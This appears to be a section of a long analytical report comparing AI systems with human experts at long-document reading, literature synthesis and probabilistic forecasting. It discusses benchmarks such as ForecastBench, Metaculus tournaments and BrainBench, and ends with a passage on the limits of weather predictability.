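*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that more surrounding text lowers a model's performance even when the model has found the right passage. *UNREAL* (2026) found that irrelevant passages chosen by a search tool, which tend to resemble the right one, did more harm than random passages. Training seems to fix some of this weakness. The developers' report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a test in which irrelevant documents cut a model's score on factual questions by 30–40%, compared with having no documents. After the developers trained it on examples with irrelevant text, the loss was 10%.

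Good models still struggled with long texts in 2026. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test on very long documents, every model that read the documents directly, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did worse on longer ones. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 37% of questions about single documents and 43% of those that spanned several. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) had models search long lists of words for runs in alphabetical order. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic versions, but accuracy generally fell steeply when the researchers added near-misses or made the search harder in other ways. The task is clerical, and a short computer program could do it perfectly, so it measures sustained attention more than comprehension.

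Software around the model can help it handle large volumes of text. *SciTrek* (2025) tested numerical questions about collections of scientific articles, and every model became less accurate as the collections grew. The only method whose accuracy held steady processed the articles in chunks of 16,000 tokens and ran database queries to get its answers. This works for questions such as how many articles have more than five authors, but it is less suited to a novel, where the importance of a remark in chapter 3 may become clear only in chapter 30.

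Almost none of these tests compares models with people. They compare a model's performance on long texts with its performance on short ones, or with that of other models. Someone who read three novels in a row might well forget that Stuart was vegan, though a person with a week to take notes and reread would probably do better. The results show that models read long texts less reliably than short ones, but not whether they read better or worse than people.

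*Literary Evidence Retrieval* is an exception. A model receives a whole literary work and a passage of criticism with one quotation missing, and has to supply it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the correct quotation for 63.7% of 292 passages. On 40 passages that human experts also tried, its best result was 62.5% and theirs was 50%, a lead of five quotations. The task requires some interpretation, but the works and much of the criticism may have been in the model's training text, so it may have memorized some of the answers.

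### Drawing a literature together

A literature review is a harder test, because the reader has to find the relevant work, judge its quality and draw an overall conclusion from it. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a trustworthy synthesis separates what researchers observed from how they interpreted it, and results that others have reproduced from those from a single laboratory. It should also make clear which conclusions are the reviewer's own.

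Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested AI tools on every stage of a literature review. The topic was the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Schultz had already led a human review of 102 articles, 18 of which discussed the plume in any depth, so the researchers knew what the tools should find. They did not give the tools the earlier review.

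Five tools searched for the articles. The best found 42, and all five together found 57. Limited access explains much of the shortfall. After the researchers logged two of the tools into a university library, OpenAI's Codex found 82 articles, up from 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79, up from 15. Some older articles are online only as scanned images, so no search could match the phrase in them. More capable models alone will not remove these practical obstacles to reading everything.

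The researchers then gave three tools all 102 articles. Each tool identified all 18 substantial ones but also labeled many others substantial. Codex put 84 articles in that class, Google's NotebookLM 83 and Claude Code 52. The tools were far better at quoting the articles than at judging which were substantial. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code matched the article word for word, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101.

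Finally, each tool wrote a synthesis on ten set themes. Two experts rated the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A was Schultz, and Reviewer B was a storm researcher who had not taken part in the earlier review.

| Tool | Accuracy, A | Insight, A | Accuracy, B | Insight, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
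| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the syntheses were largely accurate but offered little insight. Reviewer B clearly shared that view, but Reviewer A gave Claude Code 4.2 for insight, and two reviewers who differ this much can't settle the question. The instructions also encouraged caution by penalising unsupported statements without rewarding justified interpretations. The tools ran on entry-level subscriptions, and newer releases have since overtaken the models they used.

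The individual mistakes are more informative. NotebookLM's synthesis reported "absolute consensus", although the instructions forbade calling anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. It also attributed a sentence from a referee's comment on a manuscript to the published article. One of the three syntheses repeated a mistake from several of the articles by describing the plume as warm and moist. The 1968 article that first described the mechanism has warm, dry air above a moist layer, and a good reviewer would have caught the mistake.

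The experts did not rate a human-written synthesis in the same blind test, so the scores cannot show whether the tools did better or worse than a human reviewer. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) makes that comparison for short summaries that answered ten clinical questions. The specialists preferred the summaries by human experts, which scored highest on every measure, although they sometimes struggled to tell which summaries a person had written. Human experts clearly beat GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on most measures. Their lead over Claude Sonnet was not statistically significant, which is parity only in the weak sense, and all three models are old.

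### Picking the real result

One of the boldest claims about machine reading rests on BrainBench, a test that pairs abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with versions in which the result has been changed. Human experts and language models had to pick the original. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that the models were right about 81% of the time on average, and the experts about 63%. A model trained further on neuroscience papers did better still.

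The researchers inferred each model's choice from perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, rather than from an answer in words. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the choice. If one version had a perplexity of 1.5 and the other 2.2, the model would be counted as choosing the first.

This is evidence that patterns from thousands of papers can help to identify a result, which is relevant to forecasting as well as reading. But recognising which of two finished abstracts is genuine is easier than predicting what an experiment will find. The neuroscientists were also working from memory in a field too large for anyone to keep up with, conditions in which a machine that has read more should have the largest advantage.

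A follow-up paper, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), makes the result harder to interpret. Its models were trained on scientific text that ran backwards, and they also excelled at BrainBench, so a model can do well on this test without reading in any way that a person would recognise. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with human experts using models from 2025 or 2026.

### Form and meaning

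The linguist Emily Bender denies that success on such tests amounts to understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is the marks and sounds of a language. Meaning is the relation between those forms and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, because its data does not contain that relation.

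Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

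One reply is that the patterns in text carry a lot of information about the world that produced it. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could work out the board position from the model's internal numbers, and when they changed those numbers, its next moves changed to fit the new position. The model had apparently built something like a board from form alone. Othello is an easy case, though, because the moves determine the position exactly, which no amount of text can do for something like the taste of fish.

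Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill also reply that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. People understand the word "quark", for example, without having seen one. Many current systems also learn from images, or from whether a program runs or a proof passes a check. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning from such data, so their argument has less force against these systems than against the text-only models of 2020.

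Whether behaviour could settle the dispute depends on the claim. The octopus story includes a testable prediction that systems trained on form will fail when they have to apply words to an unfamiliar situation. Current models give passable advice about bears, but this is weak evidence against the prediction because the web is full of such advice. New mathematical proofs are better evidence of coping with the unfamiliar, but Bender could fairly answer that mathematics is as close to pure form as language gets. A more direct test would give a system only the manual for a newly invented machine that nobody else has written about, and have it talk someone through a repair that the manual does not cover. If it did this as well as a good technician for many different machines, the prediction would be wrong.

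The other claim is that a system with no intentions or experience of its own cannot understand anything, however well it performs, so no behaviour could refute it. Russell's argument does not depend on this claim. It requires machines that can extract from a text whatever would help them make good decisions, which is a matter of performance.

### Beyond speed

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, noticed that one group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have more viscous blood. Hardly anyone had read both. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support. Russell had this kind of reading in mind when he speculated that biologists might already have the evidence for a cure for cancer.

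To read far better than humans, a machine would have to make such connections regularly, and speed is only a small part of that. It would need access to the papers, including the old and expensive ones. It would have to tell a study that establishes a point from one that mentions it in passing, which the Spanish plume tools did badly. It would also have to detect when a whole field is repeating a mistake, and be as accurate on the last document as on the first.

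A fair test would give a system and a team of specialists the same library and several months. The specialists should have ordinary search software but no language models. Judges who did not know the source of each report would check it for errors, including some that the organisers had planted in the library. The organisers would also pay for experiments on the most promising new connections from each side, since these may be wrong. If the system won in one field, it would be superhuman at reading that field, compared with a team of specialists. To claim more, its developers would have to repeat the test in fields as different as law, history and medicine.

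## Prediction: how AI compares with the best human forecasters

Answers in a model's training text spoil many reading tests, but not forecasting tests, because the answer to a question about next month does not exist yet. A person and a machine each state a probability before the outcome is known.

The main difficulty in comparing forecasters is telling skill from luck. When good forecasters give events a 70% chance, three in ten of those events should not happen, so a single outcome reveals very little. Even a hundred questions may not show which of two similarly skilled forecasters is better, and many of the disputes below stem from this difficulty.

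### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

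Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% can expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. One who exaggerates and says 90% can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who says 50%. No forecaster, however intelligent, can expect to beat 0.21 on such questions without learning something that changes the odds.

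In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began to report scores on a scale called the Brier Index, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* recounts. The formula is:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 on the index, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score does. For the best forecasters, an improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score adds about two points to the index.

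Forecasting scores depend on how hard the questions are. Anyone can get a nearly perfect score by predicting whether the sun will rise, so a fair comparison between AI and human forecasters must either use the same questions for both or adjust for difficulty.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly issues two kinds of new questions. Software generates the dataset questions from templates and regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The market questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or post probabilities. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill in some ways, because many concern one-off events. On dataset questions, a machine gains a lot by looking up large amounts of data and calculating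 how often something has happened before.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have since answered other questions, so ForecastBench adjusts all scores for difficulty. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017 Brier points by early 2026. They estimated that this gap equaled about a year of AI progress and extrapolated that AI systems would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

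The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The institute tested the assumption that the top system, from a company called Cassi AI, and the superforecasters are equally accurate, and got a p-value of 0.41. If they were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference real. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

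This is parity only in the sense that the data cannot show whether AI or the best human forecasters are better. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with outperformance. It also warns that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May, and 17 submissions ranked above them by July on a preliminary leaderboard that counts only those questions. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median, the first time a named system had done so.

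Cassi's entry combines language models with software that breaks a question into sub-questions, searches the web for each one and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability. xAI took a simpler approach in its earlier entry, as Bastani and colleagues describe. It gave a preview of Grok 4.20 search tools, had it forecast eight times and averaged the answers.

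The median forecast of a group is usually more accurate than most of its members, because individual errors partly cancel out. A reader of an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute complained that comparing one model with such a median was unfair to the model. The complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts. Still, matching the median is harder than matching a typical superforecaster.

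### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, which organises many of the superforecasters, sells their forecasts to governments, charities and businesses, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that software can replace the forecasters. Its reply to the institute, *Not So Fast*, still deserves attention because most of its objections are about the design of the test.

The superforecasters' score dates from 2024, and developers have kept improving their systems since then. This objection to the comparison matters less than the fact that humans and machines answered different questions, because people's skill probably hasn't changed much in two years. The comparison therefore depends on the adjustment for question difficulty, which only a new round of human forecasts on current questions can check.

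The company also argues that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives. It cites randomised research in which teams consistently did better than individuals. This seems right, and it limits what ForecastBench can show, because the benchmark compares AI with the median forecast of people who worked separately, which is easier to beat than the forecast of a team that discusses questions and updates its answers.

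Good Judgment has a weaker complaint about the questions. It cites market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, that have little to do with the emerging risks its clients worry about. But the superforecasters also answered ForecastBench's questions, and nobody has shown that they would have a lead on the clients' questions. In its own work for clients, Good Judgment has not found that language models equal its superforecasters, though it admits that the sample is small.

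Its last objection is that AI systems might be copying market prices. Forecasters see the market price with each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A forecaster could get a respectable score by repeating the price, without adding any information.

Good Judgment also summarises a Financial Times test of forecasting US Federal Reserve decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market-based trackers. The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for instance, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast dipped below 90%.

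The superforecasters were right, but their advantage by the Brier score was small. A forecast of 92% scores 0.0064 when the event happens, and a forecast of 100% scores 0. If the Federal Reserve had decided otherwise, the forecast of 100% would have scored 1, the worst possible. It would take many such decisions to establish that the superforecasters' extra confidence reflected skill.

### The copier line

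In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tried to calculate how well a pure copier would do. The analysis is unreviewed and Dominus is a pseudonym, so it needs some caution, but Dominus explains the method in detail and links to the code.

ForecastBench scores a market question by taking the forecaster's Brier score and subtracting the market's own, based on the price on the day the forecasts are due. Someone who submitted exactly that price would therefore get an adjusted score of zero. To turn adjusted scores into an index, the benchmark first adds back C, the market's average Brier score over all the questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026:

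Index = (1 − √(C + adjusted score)) × 100

An adjusted score of zero gives about 72.3. But the price that forecasters see with the question is ten days older than the price used for that figure, and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score that is worse by 0.0076 on average. A forecaster who repeated the older price would score (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100, or about 70.9, which Dominus calls the copier line.

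| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Standard models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Standard models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who repeats the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The standard models in the table are ForecastBench's own runs, which Dominus used because the benchmark ran them on the same questions with and without the market price. They did barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the price, and much better when they were, though still worse than if they had simply copied it. Across the whole leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than copying the price would have.

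Dominus then tested 527 entries individually against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were demonstrably worse and none was demonstrably better. The correction is needed because hundreds of tests will produce some impressive results by luck. Without it, two entries looked significantly better than the market. Chance would produce about that many if none of the roughly 90 entries that were not clearly worse had any real advantage.

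Those two were Cassi's system, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters' median, with 0.017. The correction leaves neither lead over the market statistically significant, so anyone who uses it to dismiss Cassi's result has to dismiss the superforecasters' too. Dominus also notes that other people had singled out both entries beforehand, so it is reasonable to judge each without the correction. Judged that way, both probably beat the market.

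The tests are also harder than the post's headline suggests. Dominus writes that the 442 entries did worse than the price they were shown, but the adjusted scores compare them with the price on the due date, ten days later. Compared with the earlier price, entries would do about 0.008 better on average. Most of the 442 would still do worse than the price, but the case for Cassi and the superforecasters would be stronger.

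*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from the forecasting group Vaticinus Research, finds that leading language models contribute almost nothing beyond the price, while the superforecasters clearly do contribute in the one round of human forecasts available. The preprint covers language models rather than specialised systems such as Cassi's, which may explain part of its disagreement with Dominus.

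AI systems can fairly use market prices, since superforecasters used them too. One wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. In a separate step of Cassi's system, a language model reviews any forecast that differs a lot from the market price and may adjust it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01. But other people have to set the price first, so a system that depends on prices will be much less useful for questions that a company or ministry asks privately, where no market exists.

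Dominus also found that index scores from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026, although nobody had changed a forecast. C had risen because the later questions were harder for the market, and this lowered everyone's index. Comparing a machine's August score with the humans' April score would therefore show a gap that was partly an artefact of the rise in C.

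### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same months, which avoids both the old baseline and the adjustment for difficulty. In its FutureEval tournaments, developers enter automated forecasters, or bots, and ten hand-picked professionals, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answer some of the questions. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts.

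In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of these questions. The organisers chose the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and combined their forecasts into one. They combined the Pros' forecasts in the same way. On yes-or-no questions, they took the median.

The result is a head-to-head score. Zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative number means the Pros were better. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability for it. If the Pros gave that outcome 80%, the bots score about −1.3 for giving it 79% and about −21 for giving it 65%.

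Wilson published the spring results in September (*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, 2026) and the summer results on 1 December (*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
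| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The bots showed no clear improvement until 2025, but then nearly the whole gap disappeared in less than a year. Good Judgment's reply in July had cited Metaculus as saying that its professionals led "by a large margin", but the new results have made that statement out of date.

Given the spring interval, the Pros are unlikely to be ahead by more than about five points, whereas a year earlier they led by 20. The interval is also less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, although the number of questions was almost the same (99 against 93), so the score must have varied much less from question to question. This suggests that the two teams now give fairly similar forecasts. Metaculus reports that the Pros scored better on 64% of the spring questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

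The teams were nearly equal, but when Metaculus ranked everyone individually on the spring questions, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. There are two likely reasons for the difference. First, bots gain a good deal from being combined. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Second, the ranking adds up points over all questions, so a forecaster who skips some falls behind. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th, but its average of 23.16 points per question would have put it fifth. The best-placed bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.49, against 20.57 for the Pro just above it.

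Wilson reports that by summer, only four of the ten Pros were ahead of every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten bots, presumably because weak bots made the combined forecasts less accurate.

The best bots do more than put a question to a well-known chatbot. GreeneiBot2 runs several research processes in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to resolve a question, and combines multiple forecasts. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which give an ordinary model a standard prompt and a summary of the news. At least one of these reached the top ten in every tournament before spring 2026, when none did, so the software built around a model evidently matters more than it used to. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models were about six months behind specialised forecasters by November.

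In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could surpass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. It based this on a leaderboard of models given a standard prompt, so the results for specialised bots do not show that the projection was too cautious.

### The Metaculus Cup

AI's best-known victory came in a different Metaculus competition, the Metaculus Cup, which anyone may enter. On 5 September 2026 a bot won the summer cup, the first time an AI had done so, and other bots came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Hundreds of entrants forecast questions such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

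The Cup result is weaker evidence than the matches against the Pros, even though it sounds more impressive. The people in the Cup are whoever chose to enter, not necessarily the world's best forecasters. They compete for shares of $5,000, so few can afford to make it a full-time job. Points go to those who are closest to the truth for longest, which favours an entrant that can update its forecasts at any hour.

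Luck also matters more at the top of a ranking than in a comparison of averages. If 20 bots and 20 people of equal skill entered a contest, a bot would win half the time, and bots would take both of the top two places about a quarter of the time. The order can change late in the season. The 20 August leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) had bots in first, fourth and fifth place. About two weeks later, bots were first, second and fifth.

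De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close to human performance. His change of mind has some value as evidence because he had publicly taken the opposite view, but he now has a professional interest in the technology.

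Some developers point to profits instead of rankings. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one of Preseen's founders used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. That is equivalent to doubling the money nearly 16 times in a row. A gambler staking everything on fair coin tosses would manage 16 doublings about once in 65,000 attempts. Millions of Americans use these markets, so a few enormous wins are likely even without skill, and the founder's trading would not have been reported if he had lost his $35. His result may well reflect real skill, but luck could also explain it.

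The rival company FutureSearch has a less dramatic but more useful record. Its AI bets when its forecasts differ from market prices, and Hindustan Times reports that an initial $100,000 had grown by 6% since June. A few months of trading is also too short to show whether AI can beat market prices instead of copying them, but steady gains over several years would be strong evidence that it can.

### Forecasting the success of 30 ventures

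Researchers have also compared AI with managers and investors, instead of professional forecasters, on business forecasts. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a 2026 preprint, Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan and his colleagues Peterson and Wilde tested whether AI could predict which new products would attract money. They used 30 American technology projects that were raising funds on Kickstarter in autumn 2025. All had launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers registered every forecast before the results came in.

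GPT-5 wrote an anonymous summary of about 500 words for each of the 30 projects. Each model then read the summaries in pairs and predicted which project would raise more. Every pair appeared in both orders, which made 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons, and counting each project's wins gave a complete ranking. The researchers compared this ranking with the final fundraising ranking using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one.

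The human forecasts came from 346 managers recruited online and three investors with MBA training. The managers made three comparisons each. The investors ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without using any technology.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Share of the top five's money captured |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | More than 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 50% |
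| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 85% |

Gemini put about 79% of pairs in the right order. The preprint gives the best investor's figure as 67% in one place and about 60% in others. The difference in correlation between Gemini and the managers is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). The difference between Gemini and the best investor falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063), and that comparison also favors the AI because it sets the best of about 20 models against the best of three people. However, most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini's result was not an isolated lucky one.

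The projects raised anything from $10 to almost $482,000, so an investor mainly needs to find the few big successes. For the last column of the table, Csaszar and colleagues calculated the money raised by each forecaster's five favourites as a share of the money raised by the true top five. Surprisingly, the managers did about as well on this measure as the leading models and much better than any of the investors. The managers had trouble ordering the mediocre projects, which affects the correlation a great deal but hardly affects the money.

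The managers' combined ranking also relied on one person's judgement for most comparisons, because the managers made only 346 × 3 = 1,038 judgements for 870 comparisons. If ten managers had judged each pair, more of their errors would have cancelled out and the ranking would probably have improved.

None of these people was a superforecaster, and all of them worked only from a short summary, while a real investor could try the product or call the founders. The models did worse in absolute terms on a second set of 26 projects, for which there was no human comparison. The study is good evidence that some models from 2025 could rank such projects more accurately than ordinary managers under these conditions, but it provides little evidence about how they compare with the best investors.

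When the researchers merged the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the correlation was 0.67, lower than for Gemini's ranking alone. They did not test people who could talk to the model and then revise their rankings, which is how forecasters now tend to use AI.

### Which human forecasters AI has passed

ForecastBench may soon provide a better test. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round of forecasts from superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace those from 2024. It does not appear to have published any results by early December. The autumn Metaculus Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no winner yet.

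The state of the evidence differs a lot from one comparator to the next.

| Comparator | Position in early December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Median member of the public | Passed by 2025 | ForecastBench leaderboard |
| Managers recruited online, on 30 ventures | Passed at ordering them all, matched at finding the biggest successes | Csaszar and colleagues |
| Entrants in the Metaculus Cup | Passed by the two best bots, in one season | Hindustan Times |
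| Median of superforecasters who worked separately in 2024 | Matched | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Team of ten Metaculus Pros | Matched by a team of ten bots | Wilson |
| Best individual Metaculus Pros | Not passed by any single bot | Wilson |
| Market prices | Not demonstrably passed, though Cassi's system may have done so | Dominus |
| Superforecasters who discuss questions and update together | Not tested | Good Judgment |

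"Matched" in the table means that the best AI systems are roughly level with the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. On these questions, the systems are superhuman compared with the general public, but nobody has shown that they are superhuman compared with superforecasters. AI may still be weak at conditional forecasts, which predict what would follow if some other event happened. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI remained worse at those than top superforecasters.

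AI is clearly faster and cheaper than human forecasters. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch's AI produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

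## How far ahead anyone can see, and whether better forecasts make better decisions

The best AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. How far they could surpass those forecasters depends on how much of the future anyone can know. No machine can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, and some forecasting questions may have a similar limit. Russell's argument also assumes that better forecasts produce better decisions, but they often don't.

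### The best possible score

Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out beforehand, an event has a probability p of happening. A forecaster who states a probability q has an expected Brier score of:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is the forecaster's own error, which disappears when q equals p. The remainder, p(1 − p), is the lowest average score any forecaster can achieve, however intelligent. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.21 when p is 0.7 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. On events with a true chance of 70%, someone who always said 65% would average 0.2125, only 0.0025 above the minimum.

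Nobody knows where the floor is, because p depends on what counts as obtainable information. Say a candidate has a 70% chance of winning on public information, and a private poll will move that to either 90% or 50%, with equal probability. Someone who sees the poll can expect to score (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17. Someone who could read every voter's mind might get close to 0. If a forecaster averages 0.21 on such elections, we can't tell from the score alone whether they have reached the limit or just lack the poll.

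A good Brier score at least shows that the lowest achievable score is no higher. Good Judgment put the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions at about 0.039 in spring 2026, against 0.059 for the best AI at the time. Luck aside, nobody could beat the superforecasters by more than 0.039 on those questions, because a perfect score is 0. Even that improvement would be valuable. A score of 0.039 is about the best anyone can expect on events with a 96% chance, and someone who could tell in advance which 4% of them won't happen could soon make a lot of money.

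### How errors grow

Weather is the best-studied case of a limit on foresight. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather grow into large errors in the forecast.

Suppose errors double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless when the temperature is off by 3.2 degrees. An initial error of 0.1 degrees gets there after five doublings, or 10 days. If better instruments cut the initial error to 0.01 degrees, the forecast lasts 16.6 days. The general rule is:

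extra days = doubling time × log₂(improvement in accuracy)

Measurements ten times more accurate therefore add 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate add about 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate add about 40. Under this rule, each further 6.6 days requires another tenfold gain in accuracy, but there is no limit to how far ahead we can forecast, because someone can always build better instruments.

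In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the real atmosphere is harder to predict than this. Errors in small features, such as individual gusts, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and they spread to the large systems. Each refinement of the measurements then extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first refinement added four days, the second two days, the third one day and so on, an infinite number of them would add only eight days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, and it puts a finite limit on how far ahead they can forecast.

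The usual figure for the limit of useful weather forecasts is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Later work has changed the figure only slightly. A 2019 study they cite found that cutting today's errors in a forecast's starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

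### What AI weather models have added

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather, whereas conventional models solve the equations of physics. On many common measures, the AI models are now more accurate than the best conventional ones, and they use a tiny fraction of the computing power. But they lack the butterfly effect. After tiny changes to the starting conditions, their forecasts drift apart much more slowly than expected from theory.

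Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, think the lack of a butterfly effect is part of the reason the forecasts are good. Because the training data leave out small, fast features of the weather, a model can learn how those features affect large systems on average without learning the rapid error growth they cause. One test used Pangu-Weather, whose four separate networks move the forecast forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour network's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. The 1-hour network, which is exposed to more of the fast detail, behaved more like the real atmosphere, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days.

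AI models poorly predict extreme events that have no precedent in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether physics missing from the models is part of the cause. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), which tested four recent AI models, concludes that future models need better physical constraints to predict extreme events reliably.

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, until its forecast matched the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and in a subset of 61 cases the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary measurement errors, so the adjusted conditions could have been the true ones.

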